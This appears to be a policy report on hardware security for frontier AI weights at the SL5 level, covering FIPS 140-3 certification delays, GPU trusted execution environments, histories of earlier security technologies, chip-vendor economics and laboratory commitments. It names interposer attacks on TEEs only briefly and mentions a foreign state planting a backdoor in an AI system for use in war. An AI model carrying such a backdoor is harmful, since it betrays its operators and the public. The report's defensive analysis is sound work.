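| NIST checks the answers | 14 days | Not yet reached |

The Nitro module spent nearly all of its 377 days waiting, and that wait has since become much shorter. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists 295 modules in the queue on June 28, 2026, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows 181 on November 30. Only 13 of those 181 were waiting for a review to begin, nine of them for about a month or less. The other four were SK hynix drives that had been on the list since 2025. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives the wait as close to two years, which is no longer true of most modules.

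The programme has recovered from a very slow start. NIST began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in 2022 but had validated only 19 by February 2024, when it announced provisional approvals to clear the backlog, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. atsec's *updates on the acmvp at icmc 2026* describes NIST's work with laboratories and vendors to automate parts of the process.

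At the current pace, a new module would need at least five to seven months. That allows two to four months for testing, 77 days for the stages the Vera module has gone through, and 23 days for questions and answers. This estimate excludes the vendor's preparation, which can take longer than the testing.

Certification costs little by the standards of the chip industry. NIST charges $17,500 to review a new Level 3 module in 2026, and up to $4,000 more if the report is complex or poorly written. ABI Research estimates that the total, including laboratory and consultant fees, can easily reach $200,000, which is $2 per accelerator when spread over 100,000 of them.

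### The certified GPU

Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the H100, a data-centre GPU, has passed FIPS 140-3 at Level 2 (certificate number 5446). Corsec was NVIDIA's consultant for the validation.

sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the H100 as under test from February 22, 2024. Corsec gives no date for the certificate, but atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate number 5445 to July 28, 2026 and number 5461 to August 5, so the process took about 29 months, far longer than five to seven. By then, NVIDIA had replaced the H100's generation with Blackwell and was moving on to Rubin.

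The certificate is also of limited use for SL5. Level 2 requires the module to show evidence of tampering, so a careful inspector should notice if someone has opened it, but does not require it to erase its keys. FIPS 140-3 testing does not cover whether the firewall around the GPU's memory keeps the host out. The H100 can meet every requirement of its certificate while the weights are stored unencrypted in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

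NVIDIA's Vera module was under review in early November 2026 but no longer appeared among the 172 modules that NIST displayed at the end of the month. It may have passed, giving NVIDIA a newer certificate, or it may be one of nine modules that NIST does not display.

### Yearly chips and frozen versions

NVIDIA releases a new accelerator roughly every year and updates its firmware and drivers more often. If each certificate takes 29 months, the certified accelerator will always be about two generations old. A six-month process would solve most of this problem for the chips, but not for their firmware.

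Apple, which releases new operating systems every year, is in a similar position. On November 30, 2026, NIST was still reviewing the cryptographic modules for version 26. Apple had already sent a laboratory the modules for version 27 in October, according to NIST's *IUT List*.

Updating a certified module is cheaper than getting a new certificate. NIST charges between nothing and $5,500, depending on the change, and $2,500 for updates that fix published security flaws. But the operator still has to wait for approval. If a vendor releases firmware every month and each approval takes three months, the newest version is never certified. When somebody finds a serious flaw, the operator has to choose between certified firmware that attackers know how to break and repaired firmware without a certificate. At SL5 the repaired firmware is nearly always the better choice, so a rule requiring certified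 versions could make the cluster less secure.

Even ordinary maintenance can take a machine out of its certified configuration. NVIDIA repairs certain Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, and warns that this changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so attestation fails although nobody has attacked the GPU. If the certified configuration included one of these drivers, the operator would have to either stop using the repaired GPU or depart from the certified configuration.

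### Certified parts in an uncertified cluster

The highest ratings have gone to small products. Smart-card chips commonly reach EAL5 or EAL6, and the Dutch company Fox-IT has a data diode certified at EAL7. Devices with the top FIPS rating for physical security are also small. An American attempt in the 1980s to create a market for larger top-rated systems failed.

A laboratory could try to assemble a secure cluster from small certified parts, but each evaluator tests one product and assumes that its surroundings behave as the vendor describes. The TEE.fail attack would have broken the combination of GPU and processor even if evaluators had certified each against its own security target, because NVIDIA leaves defense against interposers to processor makers, who exclude interposer attacks from their threat models.

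The number of combinations also grows quickly. If a cluster has ten kinds of component and the laboratory allows three firmware versions of each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations, and an evaluator can test only a few.

Smart-card makers have a method for combining certificates. The chip's evaluators write a report listing the conditions that any software on the chip must meet, and the operating system's evaluators check those conditions instead of examining the chip again. This works because a card has only two or three layers, all on a single chip. Common Criteria also has a procedure for combining separate products, but the procedure's highest grade covers only attackers two levels below the strongest on the Common Criteria scale.

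Commercial Solutions for Classified comes closest to what a cluster needs, because the NSA approves the combination of components as well as the components themselves. Its templates cover fairly simple arrangements, such as two layers of encryption on a link. The NSA could write a template for an AI cluster, but the template would have to specify how the hosts, accelerators, switches and verifiers depend on one another, and suitable certified accelerators would have to exist.

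### Who should accredit an SL5 site

Thiergart and colleagues require few certificates. They call for FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the encryptors between sites but none for accelerators. Instead, the laboratory tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that memory isolation keeps the host out, attestation works and the chip rejects unsigned code. This avoids the delay of certification, but a sample test would probably miss a deliberately hidden flaw.

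The draft adopts the government's construction rules for buildings, but the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility instead of a government inspector. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against OC5 attackers, whether Type 1 equipment is necessary, and whether self-accreditation provides any meaningful assurance.

Experience in other industries suggests that self-accreditation is the weaker choice. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, and found that organisations are less likely to comply fully without independent checks.

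The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. American health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment at first, and found widespread violations once they began auditing.

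Outside checks have failed too. Some scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies fell so far behind that some agencies used unauthorised services. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

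These cases are better evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which regimes protect organisations best, and most of the failures they describe involve basic precautions that any SL5 laboratory should already have taken. But an SL5 laboratory would face the same conflict of interest. Its security officer could delay the laboratory's most important model by refusing to accredit a new data centre, and no outsider would know if the officer gave in to pressure to approve it.

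### Alternatives to certifying the cluster

A laboratory could ask for certificates only for the small parts on which everything else depends, such as roots of trust, encryptors and data diodes. These change less often than accelerators, and evaluators can examine them thoroughly. FIPS 140-3 already allows part of a chip to be certified on its own. NIST's current list includes cryptographic "sub-chips" (blocks inside larger chips) from Samsung and KIOXIA. A block like Caliptra could be certified the same way, and chip makers could reuse much of the evidence from one generation to the next. But the accelerator's memory isolation, which SL5 depends on, would remain uncertified.

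Another approach is to certify the process by which a company designs, tests, signs and updates its products. A new firmware version would then need no separate approval if the company followed the approved process, which suits products that change often. The rules for chemical plants worked in a similar way, setting 18 security goals and letting each plant propose how to meet them. However, inspectors need time and expertise to judge each plan, and experts told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may focus on meeting the requirements rather than on improving security. Even a sound process offers limited protection against a state that has recruited one of the people who run it.

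The most direct alternative is to have elite testers attack the working cluster continuously. They can examine the current firmware, the connections between products and the behaviour of the staff, which certificates tend to miss. Of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues outline for AI, only the one with government-enforced standards includes independent penetration testing by the government. They rate that regime highest for security, most capable of defending against states and most costly to industry.

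Testing cannot establish that no flaws remain. Suppose a cluster has 20 exploitable flaws and the testers have an 80 per cent chance of finding each one. On average they will miss four, and the chance that they find all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. An OC5 attacker needs only one of the missed flaws, or a few that work together.

The testers would also need skills close to the attackers', and most people with those skills work for intelligence agencies. An agency's team might know of a flaw in the laboratory's equipment that the agency is using against foreign targets. Reporting the flaw would help protect the weights, but the agency could then lose its access to those targets, so the laboratory would need to agree with the agency in advance on which flaws the testers must disclose.

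## How long earlier security technology took

Certifying an existing product takes months or years. Turning a research idea into a product has usually taken longer, and earlier security technologies give some sense of how much longer. In the table, "wide use" means that most new machines of the relevant kind include the technology.

| Technology | First publication | Working prototype | First product | Wide use | Publication to product |
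|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module | 1997 | 1999 | 2002 | 2016 | 5 years |
| Intel SGX | 2013 | 2014, emulated | 2015 | 2021, on servers | 2 years |
| Encrypted server memory | 2000 | 2005 | 2017 | 2021 | 17 years |
| TEE on a single GPU | 2018 | 2018, partly emulated | 2024 | Not yet | 6 years |
| TEE across a rack of accelerators | 2020 | 2020 | 2026 | Not yet | 6 years |
| CHERI | 2012 | 2012 | 2026, a microcontroller | Not yet | 14 years |
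| seL4 verified kernel | 2005 | 2009 | 2014, open-source release | Not yet | 9 years |
| VAX security kernel | 1972, the general idea | Late 1980s | None, cancelled in 1990 | Never | – |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | 2024 | Not public | 2024 | 2024, on new iPhones | Under 5 months |

How long a technology took depends partly on which earlier work is chosen as its start. SGX took two years measured from Intel's own papers, but 15 measured from the 2000 Stanford design that I count as the beginning of encrypted memory.

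Nine cases are too few to support a forecast. Most are in the table because somebody finished them, and abandoned projects leave fewer records, so the table probably overstates how often such projects succeed. But nearly all of this work was done before AI did much engineering, so some stages should now go faster.

### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip that stores keys and records which software a computer loads as it starts. In 1997 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania described a PC that checked each stage of its own start-up. In 1999 IBM began selling PCs with its own security chip and joined Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Microsoft in an alliance to write a common standard. In 2002 IBM put chips that followed the standard into its laptops. The alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, still maintains the standard.

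The TPM went from paper to product in five years, which is fairly quick, and the standard let several chip makers supply the same part. Wide use took another 14 years. The chip was cheap and old programs ran as before, but few programs used it until Microsoft added disk encryption to Windows in 2007. Microsoft then required a TPM in most new Windows PCs from 2016. The standard alone had not led to wide use, but this requirement did, because PC makers had to comply to sell Windows machines.

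The requirements changed in the meantime. Early TPMs relied on SHA-1, an algorithm for making digital fingerprints, and in 2005 cryptographers found a serious weakness in it. The chips could not switch to another algorithm, so the Trusted Computing Group wrote a second version of the standard. This version, published in 2014, supports several algorithms but is incompatible with the first.

### SGX leaves the PC

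Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create a TEE for part of a program. Intel presented the design in June 2013 and published a programming manual that September, according to NCC Group's *Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX)*. An August 2013 blog post, also called *Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX)*, guessed that SGX would take three to five years to go on sale. Its author had reason to be cautious, having helped to break TXT, an earlier Intel security technology that "never really took off".

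SGX arrived in Intel's Skylake processors in 2015, only two years after Intel first published the design. Intel had presumably done much of the engineering before it published anything. Microsoft also tested the design early, in a project called Haven that ran whole Windows programs inside an emulated version of SGX. NCC Group notes that Haven exposed problems that Intel addressed in an October 2014 revision of the manual.

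On consumer PCs, SGX never had much use beyond copy protection. Researchers kept breaking it, and in 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted its attestation keys. Intel then dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* explains that PCs with those processors could no longer play discs that depended on SGX. The attacks probably contributed to Intel's decision, but Intel would have had much more difficulty withdrawing a feature that many programs needed.

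Cloud companies had a better reason to want SGX, because their customers' data sit on machines the customers do not control. In 2019 Intel listed five companies using it in cloud services, including Microsoft and Alibaba. SGX then worked only on a family of small server processors, and larger servers needed an add-in card. It became standard on Intel's mainstream servers with the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors in 2021, according to The Next Platform's *Why Memory Enclaves Are The Foundation Of Confidential Computing*. Intel has since said it has no plans to withdraw SGX from the Xeon Scalable processors that support it.

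Moving to servers changed what SGX protected against. The consumer version gave programs about 128 megabytes of protected memory, guarded by an integrity tree. Servers needed hundreds of gigabytes, and a tree of that size would have slowed them down, so Intel left it out and used address-based encryption. This made SGX useful to cloud companies but easier to attack physically. Intel (2025) describes two of the later interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, as specific to the third Xeon generation, which had brought SGX to most servers.

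### Encrypted memory waits for a customer

The Stanford design from 2000 encrypted everything that left the processor, and researchers at MIT had built a working processor of this kind by 2005. Microsoft's Xbox 360 games console, released in 2005, encrypted part of its memory to stop owners from running pirated games. Memory encryption was therefore fast enough for a mass-market machine 12 years before AMD offered it on servers in 2017.

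Microsoft could move quickly because it controlled the console's hardware and system software and had money at stake. Server buyers had less reason to pay for encrypted memory until they started renting computers from cloud companies instead of keeping machines in their own buildings.

AMD's version also required no changes to existing programs, because the processor could encrypt all of its memory or the memory of a whole virtual machine. With SGX, developers normally had to divide a program into a trusted and an untrusted part. Intel later added whole-memory encryption, and by 2021 both main makers of server processors offered it.

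### From Graviton to the H100

In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) described a TEE for GPUs and tested it on ordinary NVIDIA cards, emulating the necessary hardware that the cards lacked. Programs ran 17 to 33 per cent slower, mainly because data was encrypted on its way to and from the GPU. The design changed only peripheral parts of the chip, such as the unit that receives commands, and left the computing cores unchanged.

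NVIDIA already had several of the pieces. Its GPUs could isolate the memory that held decoded Hollywood films so that other parts of the chip could not copy them. According to NVIDIA, the Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against attacks that disturb the chip's operation. On the Ampere A100, engineers adapted the film protection into a partial form of confidential computing, which hid a customer's data but not the code and could not detect tampering with either. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* shows how the driver and a small security processor on the A100 encrypted the transfers between them.

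The engineers asked for the remaining features late in the H100's hardware development, but NVIDIA's other teams managed to fit them in. They could hardly have done so if the chip had needed a new memory system.

The H100 reached customers in late 2022, but they could not use all of its protection immediately.

| Date | What customers could use |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | A preview of confidential computing |
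| February 2024 | The full release, for single GPUs |
| September 2024 | Single protected GPUs rented from Microsoft Azure |
| April 2025 | Servers with eight GPUs, without encryption on the links between them |

Azure was the first cloud to offer the protected H100, according to Su's *Now in General Availability*. Hande's *General Availability* (2024) recommended the service for running or training "small-to-medium sized models". Protection for an eight-GPU server came about two and a half years after the chip, because NVIDIA had to finish the firmware, drivers and attestation software.

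Protection for a whole rack followed a similar course. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a separate controller to protect the accelerators in a rack. NVIDIA instead built the protection into its own chips and links. It announced this version in January 2026, and CRN Asia reported that partners would offer it from the second half of the year.

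A design closer to what SL5 needs appeared in a chip earlier but was less successful. The GC200, an AI chip that the British company Graphcore released in 2020, had experimental support for a TEE that does not rely on the host's processor. In tests on a development board, the TEE slowed training by less than 5 per cent. The feature was still experimental when its designers described it in 2023, and a year later SoftBank bought Graphcore, which had struggled to compete with NVIDIA. Graphcore had shown that an AI chip could do without a trusted host, but it had too few customers to make the approach common.

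### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the world's largest computer makers, spent much of the 1980s building a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel ran Digital's standard operating systems in separate virtual machines and kept data of different classification levels apart. Digital designed it to meet A1, the highest class in the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for secure computers.

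The kernel worked. It was fast enough for the engineers to do much of their development in virtual machines running on it, and customers could keep their existing programs. But Digital cancelled the product in 1990, before selling any copies.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), written by the project's former manager, attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market.

Several of Lipner's colleagues reported significant demand. Both accounts can be true, because customers may want a product without placing enough orders to pay for it.

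Other companies had similar trouble. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation in the top three classes. IBM developed a high-security version of the Xenix operating system, then stopped selling it and gave it to a consulting company. Businesses did not need mandatory controls, which enforce classification rules even against a file's owner, although the Orange Book's planners had expected commercial customers to want them. A Navy experiment also found that a system built on such rules was almost unusable for sharing messages between classification levels, just as networks were making such sharing common.

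Vendors also found the requirements hard to predict. IBM expected its RACF security software to reach class C2, but evaluators gave it the lower class C1. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for C2 products, although the Orange Book required very little documentation at that level.

The government had more influence when its security requirements were lower. In 1987 it told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors could meet C2 with their ordinary operating systems, so they did not need a separate market for secure ones. Of the 76 evaluations that Lipner counts between 1984 and 1998, 32 were at C2 and only four at A1.

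Digital kept some of this work and built support for virtual machines into its next processor, the Alpha, but had cancelled the kernel that would have used that support.

### CHERI and seL4

The CHERI project began in 2010 and published its first design in 2012, but it had no full-speed research chip until Arm's Morello in 2022. CHERI changes what a pointer is, so its developers also had to adapt compilers, operating systems and programs before anyone could measure the benefits. Chip makers and software companies each had little reason to support CHERI before the other did. The first commercial chip is a microcontroller, whose buyers can recompile all of its software at once.

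The seL4 kernel posed a different problem, since it runs on ordinary processors. It belongs to the L4 family of very small kernels. In a review of the family's first 20 years, Heiser and Elphinstone call it the first operating-system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation. The researchers finished the main proof in 2009. The proof is some 200,000 lines long and covers about 8,700 lines of C code.

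| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving this kernel correct | 11 |
| Estimated proof effort for a similar new kernel | 6 |

Proving the kernel correct took five times as much work as writing it, not counting the work spent on the tools. The team expected a second kernel to need only about half as much proof work, so part of the original effort came from doing it for the first time.

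Twenty person-years is little work for a large technology company, and it does not explain why seL4 remains rare. A kernel this small leaves most of an operating system's functions to other software, and existing Linux programs need a copy of Linux running on top of it. Many commercial products used other L4 kernels that had no such proofs. Their buyers wanted a small, fast kernel and did not insist on a proof.

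### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designed it so that even its own staff could not read the requests. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log that outside researchers can inspect. The service opened to customers in October, less than five months after the announcement.

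Apple designs the phones, the server chips and the operating systems, and it runs the service. It did not have to agree on a standard with other companies, wait for a supplier to add a feature, or support other companies' old programs. It could also reuse the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that it had been putting in iPhones since 2013.

The five months understate the development time, because Apple did most of the work in secret. The service took 11 years if we count from the Secure Enclave. Apple also had an easier task than an AI laboratory protecting its weights. A request is small and the server deletes it after answering, while a frontier model stays in the memory of many chips for weeks.

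Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Among frontier AI developers, Google is probably in the best position to repeat Apple's approach, because it designs its own AI chips and data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on other companies' chips and data centres, so they have to persuade suppliers to make changes that Apple could order.

### Which delays AI can shorten

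AI should have the greatest effect on work like the seL4 proof. Researchers have already used AI agents to verify a kernel of similar size and to design a small processor. AI could also help port software to CHERI, or help with the firmware and drivers that delayed the H100's protection.

It would have helped less with the TPM, which was on sale for 14 years before Microsoft required it, or with the VAX kernel, which already worked when Digital cancelled it. Cheaper engineering lowers the number of customers a product needs to break even, so it might have saved a project like Digital's, though the product would still have needed some customers.

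## Whether commercial demand will produce it

Unlike Digital's kernel, protected GPUs already have paying customers. No law required NVIDIA to add confidential computing to its chips. Drawing on an October 2025 industry workshop, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that the company began researching it around 2019 because one customer asked.

### Who wants protected GPUs

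AI companies want to protect their models on rented machines. Hospitals want to use AI without showing patient records to a cloud company, and banks want to pool data to detect fraud without showing it to one another. NVIDIA now markets the third generation of its confidential computing technology to such customers.

Laboratories that send their weights abroad have another commercial reason to want hardware that protects the weights even from the people running the data centre. Such hardware is close to what SL5 requires. Since July 2025, American policy has been to sell allied countries complete AI systems, from chips to models, and Executive Order 14320 requires exporters' proposals to include security measures. elsiejang1 points out that local staff or a foreign state could threaten the weights in these data centres. OpenAI says it consults export control officials about its foreign partnerships.

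There is much less evidence of actual use. NVIDIA's white paper and its latest benchmark do not report how many customers turn confidential computing on, or what share of GPUs run with it. Eleven cloud providers are adopting it for Vera Rubin, which is evidence that customers will be able to rent it, but not that they do.

The circuits come with the chip, so the main drawback NVIDIA reports is lost speed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes 14 tests of a model with 397 billion weights on a B300 server. Output fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, and by 3.9 per cent on average. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of the tests reached that level. Even so, speed is no longer a strong reason for most customers to leave the protection off.

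### Where ordinary demand stops

NVIDIA's white paper attributes the demand for confidential computing largely to privacy laws, such as the GDPR in Europe and HIPAA, the American law on health records. For those customers, leaving "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope is sensible. Health regulators don't expect a hospital to stop an intelligence agency from opening a running GPU, so protection beyond what the law requires only adds to the hospital's costs.

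Customers also have trouble judging what they are buying because NVIDIA's system, as Gu and colleagues found, is hard to inspect. If buyers cannot tell strong protection from weak, a vendor that spends more on security cannot easily charge more for it.

A public standard would help, but NIST's main guidance on confidential computing does not cover accelerators. It dates from February 2023, five months before NVIDIA first offered the feature. The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA 2024) made a similar argument about secure chip factories, warning that subsidies increase supply without creating demand and proposing that critical industries be required to buy assured chips once practical standards exist.

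Even a laboratory that wants better hardware may keep buying what is available. In a note on confidential inference, Anthropic explains that the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator are not yet well established. Until they are, it relies on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software beneath its virtual machines. This is reasonable, but it means the chip vendor loses no sales by leaving the features out.

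### What security would cost a chip vendor

A rough calculation shows how large an order would have to be to change a vendor's mind. Assume that:

- the vendor sells $200 billion of accelerators a year;
- security makes every chip 3 per cent slower, close to NVIDIA's average for long prompts;
- prices fall in proportion to speed, while the number of chips sold and the cost of making them stay the same.

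The vendor then loses

$200 billion × 0.03 = $6 billion a year,

all of it profit. If the vendor keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $6 billion ÷ 0.7, or about $8.6 billion, in new orders each year to break even.

These orders would have to be ones the vendor could not otherwise get. Laboratories already buy enormous numbers of accelerators without SL5 features, so they would probably have to pay a premium for those features instead. Suppose a large laboratory spends $10 billion a year on one vendor's chips. For comparison, Anthropic has announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres, which also covers buildings and power.

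The premium is much lower if customers can switch the protection off. The second row of the table assumes that the unused circuits still take up enough chip area to cost the vendor 0.5 per cent of its revenue.

| Design | Vendor's annual loss | Premium if one laboratory pays | Premium if five laboratories pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip is 3% slower | $6 billion | 60% | 12% |
| Only customers who turn the protection on lose speed | $1 billion | 10% | 2% |

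With the optional design, the laboratories also bear the 3 per cent slowdown on their own chips, which costs each of them about $300 million a year.

The assumption about prices is the weakest. When chips are scarce, customers may pay the full price for a slightly slower one, but if a rival's chip is just as good, the vendor could lose whole orders over a small difference in speed. The slowdown is also uncertain. If encrypting the accelerator's memory slowed it by the 11 per cent that Petrie and Aarne estimated, and nobody could switch the encryption off, the annual loss would be $22 billion.

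The cost therefore depends mostly on whether customers who do not want the protection have to pay for it. NVIDIA's confidential computing can already be turned off, and memory encryption could be made optional too. Tamper-resistant enclosures could be sold separately. The loss of chip area and speed is a good reason not to make SL5 features compulsory in every chip, but it is only a weak reason not to offer them. A vendor that releases a new chip every year might still refuse to offer them because it needs the same engineers for the next chip.

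### What protection is worth to a laboratory

Converge Digest reports that investors valued Anthropic at about $965 billion in May 2026. Suppose the theft of its best model would reduce that value by 1 per cent, or roughly $10 billion, and better hardware would lower the annual chance of theft by ten percentage points. The hardware would then be worth about $1 billion a year to Anthropic. That would cover the whole premium for the optional design but only a sixth of that for the compulsory one.

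The 1 per cent is a guess, and the true loss could be smaller because a new model usually replaces the stolen one within months. The harm to everyone else could be far greater and last longer, for example if the thief used the model to develop weapons. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a war. The backdoor would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

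Nevo's other argument is that a laboratory that pays for security when its competitors do not will fall behind them. This is less convincing for chips than for other measures. According to Converge Digest, Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion after its funding round in May. If that took six months, a 3 per cent loss of capacity equalled about three days of growth. SL5's working conditions, such as network isolation, could set a laboratory back much further if they slowed down its researchers.

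### Buyers who could shift the balance

The largest laboratories could place joint orders, but they buy from several vendors. Channel Insider's *Anthropic's AI Push Signals Major Shift for Channel Partners* notes that Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its NVIDIA chips. Weights are only as safe as the least secure chip that holds them, so a laboratory would have to persuade every vendor to secure its chips or keep its best models on one kind of hardware.

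From public documentation, elsiejang1 found that NVIDIA appeared to be the only supplier of the American laboratories whose accelerators had their own TEE.

| Accelerator | TEE on the chip | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | TEE in the host's processor |
| AMD Instinct | No | TEE in the host's processor, with an encrypted link to the GPU |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | No | Root of trust and secure boot on the chip, confidential virtual machines on the host |
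| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No | Amazon's Nitro isolation, with attestation before the weights are decrypted |

A group of laboratories could agree on one specification and negotiate prices separately, which should raise fewer competition-law problems than a joint order. They could write the specification through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI founded with other leading laboratories in 2023. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes OpenAI working with others on cyber threats through the forum. The SL5 Task Force may be a better venue because it also includes chip providers, and its draft already lists the features to ask for.

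Sharing the cost is the harder problem. Once a vendor has put the circuits in its chips, laboratories that paid nothing toward them can use them too, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. To avoid this, each laboratory could promise to pay only if enough of the others do.

Cloud companies that design their own chips do not have to persuade a vendor to add security features, but Google's experience suggests that demand from their own AI laboratories is not enough. In May 2024 Google DeepMind listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" as part of its highest security level, which roughly corresponds to SL5. Seventeen months later, a Google representative told the workshop that TPUs still lacked the feature and that more demand might get it onto the roadmap. Anthropic also uses TPUs, so an obvious next step would be for the two laboratories to request the feature jointly.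 OpenAI may have a similar opportunity with the custom chips it is developing with Broadcom.

Military customers need protection against physical attack because an enemy may capture their equipment. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) describes a project called GUARD, led by Northrop Grumman and an industry consortium, to build a secure GPU module from commercial technology. The department wants security "significantly beyond what is commercially supportable", so it does not expect the market to provide it. But GUARD's budget is $4.8 million, less than half a per cent of the vendor's annual loss under the cheaper design. Its prototype is also for equipment in the field, which needs far less computing power than a frontier model.

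Foreign governments that want AI under their own control could place much larger orders. But many of them also want protection from the American supplier, and may be reluctant to depend on a root of trust that an American company controls. The US government could have more influence by making hardware security a condition of AI exports, much as Microsoft brought the TPM into ordinary PCs by requiring it. The demand would then come from regulation, and exporters might still meet the condition with today's confidential computing.

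### What the laboratories have promised

In May 2024, OpenAI publicly called for trusted computing to extend "beyond the CPU host and into AI accelerators themselves", but it did not commit to buying such hardware.

In 2025 Nevo criticised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind for promising too little security. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since set out the company's practices for models covered by the EU's AI Act, alongside its older voluntary framework.

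Anthropic has published the most detailed plans, and they support the view that competition limits what one company will promise. It introduced its present standard, ASL-3, in May 2025. Just beforehand, it narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to its change log (Anthropic 2026). The earlier version had explicitly excluded only sophisticated insiders who worked for a state. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own, but that stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action, citing RAND's judgment of SL5 as an example.

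Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level below what the SL5 Task Force wants for such systems. Anthropic says it cannot commit to even this level unilaterally, but it has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Similar terms could support a joint purchase of chips.

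Anthropic has also funded some research of its own. *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February Anthropic was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April it had chosen two other projects: a small prototype of its work under extreme security, and a way to check that answers come from a particular set of weights.

In May, Anthropic moved resources from the prototype to more ordinary security improvements and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, Anthropic (2026) had tested how much productivity its staff might lose in isolated environments, but had not built matching physical protection. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon and has added goals for the physical security of its data centres. It aims to complete most of these improvements by July 2027,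 although it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

None of these commitments includes asking a chip vendor for SL5 features. The closest public link is the Task Force's draft, in which Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but note that this does not imply endorsement. Laboratories may have made such requests privately, since contracts with chip vendors are usually confidential.

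## Government and philanthropic money

Governments and foundations could fund security that laboratories and their customers will not pay for. In 2025 IFP, a Washington think tank, published the fullest plan for this, Sella Nevo's national sprint. American agencies have since begun writing standards and guidance of the kind Nevo proposed, but public records show very little money for the hardware.

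### The national sprint

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate the work for two to three years so that the tools for SL5 are ready, even if nobody installs all of them immediately. A laboratory would then bear the cost of strict security only when a model became important enough to need it.

| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Develop secure components, confidential computing and protection for whole clusters | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with industry |
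| Transfer existing anti-tamper technology to companies | Agencies that hold it, with small-business research grants |
| Attack AI hardware at dedicated test sites | CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) or CAISI (the AI testing centre at NIST) |
| Audit the software that AI companies depend on | NSA, with CISA |
| Rewrite insecure software and make formal verification usable by non-specialists | DARPA |
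| Trace AI components from factory to data centre | Commerce Department |
| Study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible | CAISI and the Defense and Energy departments |
| Build pilot sites, then full-scale ones | Defense or Energy Department |
| Attack important AI systems every quarter | NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA |

Nevo's target for the hardware is at least level 5 on the Technology Readiness scale. Level 1 means scientists understand the basic principle, and level 9 means a complete system has worked in real use. At level 4, a tamper-sensing enclosure might detect a drill in a laboratory bench test. At level 5, it would have to detect the drill around hot, running accelerators, with coolant flowing and pumps shaking the sensors.

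Technology at level 5 is still far from being a product. Digital's VAX security kernel was well past that level when the company cancelled it for lack of buyers. Nevo would prefer a higher level, and the plan's secure data centres would give the technology a first customer.

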